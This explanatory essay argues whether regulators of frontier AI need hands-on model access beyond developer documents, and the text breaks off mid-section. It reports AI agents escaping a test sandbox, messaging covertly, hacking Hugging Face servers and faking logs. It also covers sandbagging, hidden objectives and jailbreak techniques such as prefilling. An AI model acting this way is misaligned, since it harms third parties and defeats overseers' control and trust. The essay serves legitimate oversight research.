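# Dynamic Access and Continuous Red-Teaming in the Regulation of Frontier AI

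## What regulators read today and what hands-on oversight would add

Dynamic access is a proposed way of regulating the most capable AI models. It would give a regulator, or an examiner working for one, a continuing right to test current versions of a model, ask follow-up questions and come back after something changes. Under the rules in force in 2026, officials mostly read documents instead, which the developer (the company that trains a model and controls access to it) writes about its models and safety practices.

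Frontier models are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The definition says "could" because many of the precautions the paper proposes apply before anyone knows whether a given model has such abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead includes models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Both definitions are hard to write into a statute, so laws tend to set numerical thresholds, usually for the computing power used in training or the company's revenue. California's law starts at 10^26 computing operations. Compute is a rough stand-in for capability, as Anderljung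 and colleagues warned, because better data and algorithms can also bring a model to the frontier.

### From training run to update

A frontier model's first training run can last for months. Software adjusts the model's weights, a vast set of numbers, until the model predicts the next piece of text well. During the run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. A second round of training then teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and decline certain requests. Two checkpoints from the same run can therefore behave very differently, and a test result means little without knowing which checkpoint the testers used.

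Next, employees often use the model for the company's own coding and experiments, sometimes well before its release. Oversight that starts at release misses this internal use, and Brundage and colleagues point out that even a model that is never released can cause harm.

Developers usually release a model through a chat application and an interface that lets other companies' software send it requests. Some also publish the weights, which they cannot then recall. A developer that keeps the weights private continues to change the product by retraining the model slightly, rewriting its standing instructions, adding tools, and adjusting the filters that screen requests. Users also find new ways to get more out of a model than its developer measured, which is why Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments after release when important new information comes in.

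### What lands on the regulator's desk

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the clearest account of the reasoning behind document-based rules. It examines California's Senate Bill 53, which New York and Illinois have since used as a model. Officials may lock in bad rules if they act early, but they may leave the public exposed if they wait. The bill responds by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies the power to check. In practice, there are five main kinds of disclosure, and the developer writes nearly all of them.

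A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which abilities it would regard as dangerous, how it will test for them, what safeguards it will add if a model has them, and who inside the company decides. The developer writes it ahead of any particular model and revises it roughly once a year. The developer chooses almost everything of substance in it, including where to set the danger threshold and what evidence would show that a model has crossed it. Ziosi's list of open questions for California includes how detailed these frameworks should be.

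A system card, which some rules call a model report or transparency report, describes one model's test results, known weaknesses and safeguards. The developer publishes it at or near release, and chooses which tests to run, which checkpoint to test, how hard the testers should try and how much space to give bad results. Brundage and colleagues complain that readers can rarely tell from such public material the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or left out a negative finding.

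Technical documentation describes how the company built the model, including its design, training data, computing power and testing. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to keep this documentation current and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. It leaves less room for opinion than a system card, though the developer still decides how much detail is enough beyond the required headings.

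Summaries of internal-use risk are the newest of the five. California's larger developers send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default, to cover the dangers of models the developers use internally. Each one summarizes the developer's own assessment, so the developer decides both how to assess the risk and what to pass on.

Incident reports are the only documents in the set triggered by an event. After a serious failure, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model escaping its operators' control and injuring someone, the developer has to notify the authorities within days. But the developer must first notice the event and decide that it meets the legal definition. The authorities must then sort the information they receive, which Ziosi identifies as another unsettled part of California's system.

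### One model over a year

A hypothetical model finishes training in January. In February, the company's engineers start using it as a coding agent, a system that carries out long programming tasks on its own. In April, the company releases the model with a system card reporting that it refused 490 out of 500 requests for help with dangerous biology. In June, the company connects it to a web browser. In August, it lightly retrains the model because customers have complained of needless refusals. In October, users share a prompt that gets past the refusals, and the company patches a filter. By December, engineers are already using the model's successor.

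In static document review, a regulator judges a model or a company from written material fixed at a date. An official working this way has last autumn's safety framework, the April card, a few quarterly summaries, and possibly an incident report from October, if the company judged the trick serious enough to count as an incident. The figure of 490 comes from a checkpoint from about March. Nobody outside the company knows what it would be after the August retraining, and an official who writes to ask will receive another document.

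Under dynamic access, an examiner would test the February checkpoint while it was still in internal use. In April the examiner would ask to see the ten failures and whether the 500 requests were single questions or long conversations in which the user kept pushing. The examiner would rerun the same 500 requests, plus some the company has never seen, in June and August. If refusals had dropped from 490 to 430, the examiner would know within days. In October the examiner would test the patch with variations on the trick, because a filter that stops one wording often lets a paraphrase through.

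An examiner with hands-on access still needs the documents, because the framework sets out what the company promised and the card reports the tests to rerun. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold. They recommend continuous automated monitoring only for the parts that change fast, such as the behaviour of the public interface. Governance and safety culture change slowly enough for periodic deep reviews, and a new release or a serious incident should trigger an extra one.

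### The parts of the proposal, and four words for checking

The hands-on proposal is really several proposals, and someone could accept one and reject the next:

- Levels of access determine how far in an examiner can see: the model's outputs only (black-box), some internal signals as well (grey-box), or the full internals including the weights (white-box).
- Continuous red-teaming means that people or programs attack the model as an adversary would throughout its life, retest each fix and keep adding new attacks.
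- Embedded assessment puts outsiders to work inside the developer with access like an employee's, which Anthropic and OpenAI began trying in the autumn of 2026.
- In a joint audit, two or more agencies plan and carry out a single examination on shared evidence.
- Post-deployment tracking repeats measurements of how a released model behaves and how people use it, so that someone notices changes and harms.

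People in this debate also use four words for checking interchangeably, which causes confusion. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Running the 500 biology requests is an evaluation, and somebody has to supply a standard before its numerical result can count as a pass or a fail. An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, such as the law or the company's own framework. A company can do well on every evaluation and still fail an audit, for instance because it released the model before its own safety committee had met.

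For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole organisation and have secure access to non-public information. They note that outsiders who get such access today usually do so through one-off contracts, and that the developer has a large say over the timing, the scope and what the outsiders may publish.

Inspection means examining premises, systems or records directly, normally with some authority to enter. An inspector might ask for the coding agent's February logs instead of the company's summary of them. In supervision, familiar from banking, one authority follows a company year after year, chooses when to evaluate, audit or inspect it, and can press for changes in between. Dynamic access could support any of the four, but it fits supervision best because supervisors intend to return and can make the most use of a right to do so.

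### The public bodies

The relevant US body is a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change probably came in the two weeks after 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the order directs agencies to use the new term in official communications. The centre's new name had appeared in print by 12 October, in Reuters' *US AI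 testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

Under the mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, America's AI standards centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after deployment, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Part of dynamic access therefore already exists in America on paper, by consent. But the centre is not a regulator, and under the same mission statement it is also industry's main point of contact in government and is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign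 governments.

The US centre is also weak at the moment. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform. Its officials now report informally to a White House office, which some critics expect to mute its findings and others hope will bring it money and attention. NIST is still taking comments, until 22 February 2027, on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre's weakness is a problem for anyone who wants American officials to have standing access to frontier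 models, because it is the obvious office to hold that access.

The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. It employs its own researchers and has tested leading companies' models before and after release, by agreement with the companies. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it is the only one of the three that is a regulator in the ordinary sense.

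### From 2023 to the White House accord

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues proposed an initial set of safety standards that included external scrutiny of models and monitoring after deployment, along with reporting duties that would let regulators see into development. That October, *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) reported from interviews with AI researchers that lack of access often held research back and that the access needed varied greatly by research area. Britain and the United States set up their institutes around the same time, and testing by voluntary agreement followed. California passed its disclosure law in 2025. By January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were calling for a profession of auditors with deep access to company systems as well as models. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia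 signed what *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) identifies as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The four-point plan centers on independent audits and internal controls, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it as a sign that the country would stay with self-regulation. "They're going to be policing each other," Trump told reporters, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). ABC News reported that, as of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

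## Whether documents are enough

The argument for hands-on access has four premises:

1. Regulators need to know how an AI system behaves and whether its safeguards work.
2. Documents report this selectively and as of a certain date.
3. Models, their tools and their uses inside companies change faster than the documents do.
4. Access finds what documents miss, at an acceptable cost.

A sceptic could accept the first three and still conclude that regulators only need better documents. Whether they also need access depends largely on what they would find with it in practice, and the most useful evidence so far comes from an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

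### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and datasets. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported the news in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced it. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in August, and let two outside groups investigate within agreed limits.

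The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Many copies of it were working as agents on separate tasks, often without permission to use the internet or communicate. In May, some agents started leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service, and then found a route to the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed examples of both in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could go on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When the shared service broke down in early July, the security team rebuilt it and testing resumed. The rebuild happened to wipe the messages, though the people leading it did not know about the message board.

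The test had 898 hacking problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those problems looked for answers elsewhere, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own models were responsible.

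Thorough testing of the final checkpoint of every model OpenAI released would probably not have caught the problem, because the model mainly responsible had no release version. The released set-up would also have hidden much of the behaviour. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. As an invented example, suppose a model attacks infrastructure in 1 of every 100 runs in the internal set-up and 1 of every 10,000 in the released one. An examiner who ran it 1,000 times in the internal set-up should expect about ten attacks. In the released set-up, 1,000 runs would have about a 90% chance of showing none.

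A test at the end of training also comes too late to show where the behaviour came from. OpenAI's review found that agents probed their environment and messaged each other without permission increasingly often during a training run, and that training had rewarded some of the probing. Someone reviewing the run as it happened might have spotted the trend, although OpenAI found it using monitors it had improved with hindsight. Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, wrote in September that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident. Apollo does this kind of testing professionally and was arguing for deeper access, but its claim fits OpenAI's account.

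The incident is weaker evidence for access in general. An examiner with access only to released products would have missed it, as would an official reading system cards. OpenAI's own staff had full access, and they saw several warning signs without acting on them. OpenAI thinks its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running them on these tests. An outside examiner might have found that gap by asking which tests the monitors covered, but an official could have asked the same question in a letter.

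### Why the law did not require a report

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A senior official there told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, worked through the definition, which New York and Illinois share, and concluded that the incident arguably fell outside it. Three of its four categories require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that gets round its developer's controls, but only if all of these hold:

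- The model used deceptive techniques against the developer.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The way it did so demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had hidden anything. Mission Local later reported that the outside investigators found agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* read the exclusion for evaluations as covering the test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading seems closer to the wording, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set problems, not attacks on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to meet. Under the law, that means events with more than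 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and this hack injured nobody.

The state would not have learned much from a report anyway. Under the statute, as published on Counsel Stack, the developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to. The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow duty by saying the state never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

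OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, publicly and to the EU AI Office, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes. Anthropic and Meta then said their models had also hacked real-world systems during testing. Nobody in government knows how many similar cases companies have not disclosed. But legislators could fix much of this lack of information without giving anyone access to a model. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring developers to report events that are surprising or reveal a safety failure, before anyone gets hurt.

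### Whether regulators need to know how models behave

One objection to the first premise is that regulators should oversee the company and leave the model to its engineers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Their main reason is that any rule for choosing which models to cover goes out of date. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more compute on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

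Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the law to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research or computing each year. Most duties would then concern what the company does, such as protecting its algorithmic secrets or watching for insiders sabotaging its safety systems.

A company-wide regime can still include model access, although an official could review procedures without examining a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for requirements on models within such a regime, and they think the chief task of regulation for now is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. Officials probably couldn't do that without some way to examine models. A trigger based on the company also makes broad access easier to justify, because it covers every model the company has, including those it will never release. It would have covered OpenAI's research model from the first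 day of training.

The company view also changes what an examiner should look at. Part of what went wrong at OpenAI was that one team's observation did not reach the people who needed it, and testing the model would not reveal that. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, add that an agent's risks depend on its tools, its permissions and where it operates, so an examiner would want to see the model in its working environment. They also point out that if the law draws the line by company size, smaller firms with very capable agents may escape it altogether.

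How much a regulator needs to know also depends on what the law demands. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts specific rules, such as following a named testing protocol, with broad principles, such as keeping systems safe and secure. Officials can often check compliance with a specific rule from records. A principle requires someone to judge whether the company has done enough, which is why the paper calls for regulators and third parties to monitor compliance closely. California asks for less than either. According to a state Assembly committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A state that wants only explanations can get them on paper. The first premise applies to governments that also want to know whether the safeguards work.

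### Selective documents and the penalties for lying

Defenders of documents can point out that California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that breaks the law faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. People with no access to a company can also notice when it fails to publish a document it promised. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control.

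Outsiders have a much harder time noticing that a published document is wrong. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The $1 million fine is also small for these companies. It is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which the law's fuller duties start.

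Legislators could raise the fine and hire investigators, which would probably deter some lies. It would do less to prevent omissions, because a developer can accurately report its good results and leave out a bad one that no rule requires it to mention. No penalty can make people report what they don't know. For example, if the people leading OpenAI's July repair had written to the state that week, they could have truthfully described an outage and a successful fix.

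### Whether updates can keep up

Documents can be updated. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, lists regular updates to the safety framework as a common requirement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies also commit to testing models before deployment, during training and afterwards, and to revising their policies over time.

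It is hard to decide what should trigger an update. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that neither California nor New York defines which changes to a system require new disclosures between the quarterly summaries. The EU calls for a new assessment when a model's capabilities change significantly, but the company decides what counts as significant. Kwon and Casper expect the problem to be worst inside companies, where engineers can keep retraining a model and connecting it to other systems without the version numbers and release dates that customers need. New abilities also tend to appear there first. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them.

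UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has suggested retesting a model when it overtakes the previous best during training, when it gains a tool such as web search, or when outside research gives users a new way to draw out its abilities. It would help if the law required a new document at each of those points. Even so, an incident can unfold quickly. The OpenAI episode took ten weeks from the first stray message to the company's discovery that its models had hacked Hugging Face, so all of it could have fitted between two quarterly summaries.

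A safety case is a more ambitious document, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer splits the overall claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so that when the evidence changes, readers can see which claims have lost their support. A safety case from OpenAI might have included the claim that models under test cannot reach the internet, supported by the company's own checks of the test environment, which OpenAI says it had tested and validated. When a team saw an agent online in late May, that would have disproved the claim, and the company would have had to fix the environment or stop the test.

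This seems like the best version of the case for documents, but it only works if someone brings the new evidence to whoever maintains the safety case, and at OpenAI that step failed. *AI Testing Should Account for* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer, 2025) raises a separate problem for safety cases that rest on test results. A model may understand its circumstances and reason strategically, and then its good behaviour in tests may not predict how it behaves in use. Apollo Research accepts the safety case as a format but argues that evaluators need persistent, deep access to verify the claims in it.

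OpenAI has asked for more than reporting requirements. In August it called on California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for such safeguards. And if developers were required to monitor their own models, officials would still be reading the developers' accounts of what the monitors found.

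### What access costs and what it misses

Written duties are clear and fairly cheap. A company can tell whether it has filed a report, but it cannot easily predict what an examiner with open-ended access will ask for. Arnold and Llerena think that even much fuller reporting could stay affordable. Companies could put most events in periodic reports, send a brief notice during an emergency and the details later, and combine and anonymise some cases so that nobody suffers for having looked for problems. But examiners need skills that are in short supply. Gardhouse and colleagues note that METR, one of the groups that investigated the OpenAI incident, employs 30 people who work almost entirely on the risks of agents.

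Testing also has limits. It can reveal failures, but even a thousand clean runs do not show that a model is safe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but not replace them, since internal teams know their systems best. The Forum has an interest in saying so, but Apollo Research, which has the opposite interest, concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders can.

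Officials with access can make mistakes too, and secrecy makes them hard to catch. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the position to catch errors. It recommends independent assessors, as well as published criteria for the companies that get early access to the models.

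These objections show that access is not enough by itself, as most of its supporters would agree. Apollo Research replies that outside evaluators could spread their expertise across several developers, and could review sensitive material while reporting only their conclusions. That would make access cheaper per company and less risky for trade secrets, but only if most of the big developers took part. The least settled question is still whether evaluators with access would find enough to justify the expense. The OpenAI incident suggests that there are important things to find, but it can't show that an outsider would have found them in time.

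### A report from March or a model in November

The hypothetical model discussed earlier refused 490 of 500 dangerous biology requests in March. Suppose two regulators want to know in November whether it still refuses them. The first, the reader, has a full and truthful report that the developer wrote in March. The second, the tester, has live access to the model but has never seen a document about it.

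The reader of the report knows what the ten failures looked like, how the developer trained the model, which other models its staff were using at the time, what it promised to do if a test went badly, and who could stop a release. She can't learn from the report what the developer has done to the model since it was written.

Suppose a tester can query a model but hasn't seen the developer's documents. He sends it 500 dangerous requests, and it refuses 430. He can also try a trick that users shared last week, or test what the model does with a browser. But he cannot tell whether 430 refusals is worse than before, or whether it breaks a promise the developer made. He may spend weeks rediscovering a weakness the developer has already written up. He also knows nothing about the company's other models, or about any alerts its staff have ignored.

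If the reader hands over her report, the tester can rerun the original 500 requests under the original conditions. If the model again refuses 430, the refusal rate has dropped from 98% to 86%, a change far too large to be explained by chance. If the company had promised to stay above 95%, the regulators can also pursue a violation.

Neither a report from March 2026 nor live access to ChatGPT would have been much use against the Hugging Face incident. The report would have predated the training runs that OpenAI began in May, and the access would not have covered a model that existed only inside the company.

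### Replacing documents or checking them

The four premises therefore support checking documents rather than replacing them. Examiners need the documents as a baseline and a standard, and a regulator can only punish a false statement if the company has made one. Access also makes the penalties more credible, because a company that expects someone to rerun its tests has more reason to report them accurately. Supporters of California's approach also want more checking. In their Carnegie report, Scott Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues regard the state's law as a first step, and think California must strengthen the system of outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

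Some of the failures in 2026 call for better documents whether or not anyone gets access, starting with a duty to report near misses. An official also doesn't need access to the model to confirm that a company has published its framework. The case for access is strongest for claims that only a test or an internal record can confirm, such as a claim that a filter still works after an update or that monitors cover the company's most dangerous experiments. An examiner could take those claims from the developer's safety case and request the access needed to check them.

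## How much access an examiner needs

An examiner checking a claim in a developer's safety case must first work out what access the check requires. Typing in dangerous biology questions may be enough to check a chat filter, but checking that a model has no hidden abilities may require retraining it. The examiner has to choose between black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and also negotiate which versions of the model to test, which company records to see, and how much time, how many queries and how much computing power to get.

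### From the model's answers to its weights

With black-box access, an examiner can run test sets such as the 500 biology requests, hold long conversations with the model, devise tricks by hand, and use software that generates thousands of trick prompts and refines the ones that work. A developer can extend this access without revealing anything inside the model, for example by allowing prefilling, in which the examiner writes the first words of the model's reply. A model that would normally refuse a request sometimes complies when its reply already begins with "Sure, here are the steps".

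The next level of access lets the examiner see word probabilities. A language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and gives every candidate for the next word a probability. Suppose a model opens its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 999 times out of 1,000 and with "Sure" the other time. An examiner who asks once and sees only the output will almost certainly record a refusal, but one who also sees the probabilities will notice the 0.1% chance of "Sure" straight away. That 0.1% matters because a user who sends the request 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one "Sure".

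Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model passes on to the next while it processes a text. Researchers can train a small program called a probe to recognise patterns in them, such as one that tends to appear when the model is lying. They can also change the activations partway through processing and see how this affects the answer. An examiner who gets word probabilities or some activations, but not the rest of the internals, has grey-box access.

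Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on chosen examples. It lets an examiner find out what the model could do if someone, such as a thief with a copy of the weights, trained away its refusals. It can also bring out abilities that a model does not show in ordinary tests. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that a rival team had trained to score below their real ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, they found that outputs were an unreliable guide, probes were somewhat better, and a small amount of extra training worked best.

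An examiner who has the weights has white-box access and can do all of this without asking the developer to run anything. Attack software can also use the weights to calculate how each small change to a prompt would shift the model's answer, so it can search for a prompt that breaks the model with much less guesswork. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggest "de facto white-box" access as a compromise for developers who fear theft. The examiner can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. According to the paper, this rules out none of the testing techniques it lists.

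### Versions, records and resources

An examiner can learn a lot from a different version of the model without seeing more of its internals. Safeguards make it harder to measure what a model can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because Anthropic's filters refused some of their test prompts and sent others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Such tests are useful for judging the product customers get, but they do not establish an upper limit on what the model could do if the filters failed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to have versions without guardrails.

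The evaluator METR (2026) got such a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the final checkpoint and the model's raw written reasoning. METR worked through a query interface, so its access was fairly shallow on the usual scale, but it went well beyond what a customer gets.

Even so, METR could not settle on one estimate of how long a software task the model could complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes people. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's many attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

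Casper and colleagues would class access to those scores as "outside-the-box", a category that covers everything around the model: training data, code, documentation, deployment details, and the developer's own test results. An examiner can use these records to decide what to test. If the training data include thousands of virology papers, for example, biology is an obvious place to start.

The number of queries limits what any of these tests can show. If a model refuses all 500 dangerous requests, the examiner can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about 0.6% of similar ones (3 divided by 500). That could still mean thousands of failures a day in a popular product. To lower that figure to 0.01%, the examiner would need about 30,000 requests without a failure.

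Computing power matters because many models do better when they can spend longer on a problem. An examiner limited to short attempts may report that a model lacks an ability that a well-funded attacker could draw out. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have enough computing power to run tests in parallel and repeat them.

### How long testers have had

Time may be the scarcest resource of all. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models regards at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. A list by the blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, contains few examples that come close:

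| Model and release | Outside tester | Time before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks (accounts differ) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Under a week |
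| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

An AI model did much of the research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked it. The list includes only cases with a published duration, so it may not represent the whole industry. Some testers also received an earlier checkpoint than the one the company released.

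Short testing windows have already prevented at least one formal assessment. Apollo Research gave no formal verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed would take too long to develop. Apollo later had roughly three days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the software company MindStudio. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

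### The 2024 case against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024, outside audits of the leading private models had, as far as the public knew, relied on black-box access and a few documents. They thought this was too little, for four reasons:

- A model can receive so many different inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that switches on some behaviour.
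- Auditors cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a request fails, they may not know whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it.
- The auditors' choice of questions can skew the results, and a developer who knows the questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.
- It is hard to explain from outputs alone why a model made a decision.

Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors should disclose what access they had, and should get more access when an audit is meant to provide more scrutiny. They did not think every audit needed the model's weights, which fits Bucknall and Trager's earlier finding that access needs vary by field.

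The view has since spread. In May 2026, about 40 experts met at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. According to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, participants stressed that access once considered sufficient was no longer adequate for advanced models. One concern was that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, so examiners might need access to its raw reasoning and internal representations.

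Much of the 2024 argument was about which techniques each kind of access makes possible. More recent experiments have measured whether auditors with deeper access find more.

### The auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. The researchers taught their model about 52 supposed quirks of these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate or answers that end with film recommendations. The model learned to exploit these quirks, and the researchers then trained it not to reveal that it was doing so.

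Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, recount. Access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team that could only query the model failed, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

This is good evidence that access to outputs alone can be too little, but only one team was limited to outputs, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The result also doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did. The researchers created the quirks by training the model on documents that described them, so anyone searching the data could find the answer written down. A real model's training data would probably not describe its flaws so directly.

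Anthropic later reran the game with AI agents as the investigators. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools, which translate activations into something readable, and a search of the training data were key to winning. Both success rates may be inflated because the researchers had developed the agents on the same model.

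In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Simple black-box methods failed again. Two unusual ways of prompting had exposed the quirks in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but almost never exposed them in the new one. Inside the model, the researchers found a feature (a recurring pattern in the activations) that became active when the model exploited a quirk, for instance by giving a number needless decimal places. They did not run a new contest, so they don't know whether a team would have recognised the feature as a clue.

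### When prompting works better than looking inside

AuditBench, released in February 2026, appears to weaken the case for deep access. Its 56 test models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers installed each behaviour in two ways, then used two kinds of training to stop the models disclosing it. An AI investigator, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

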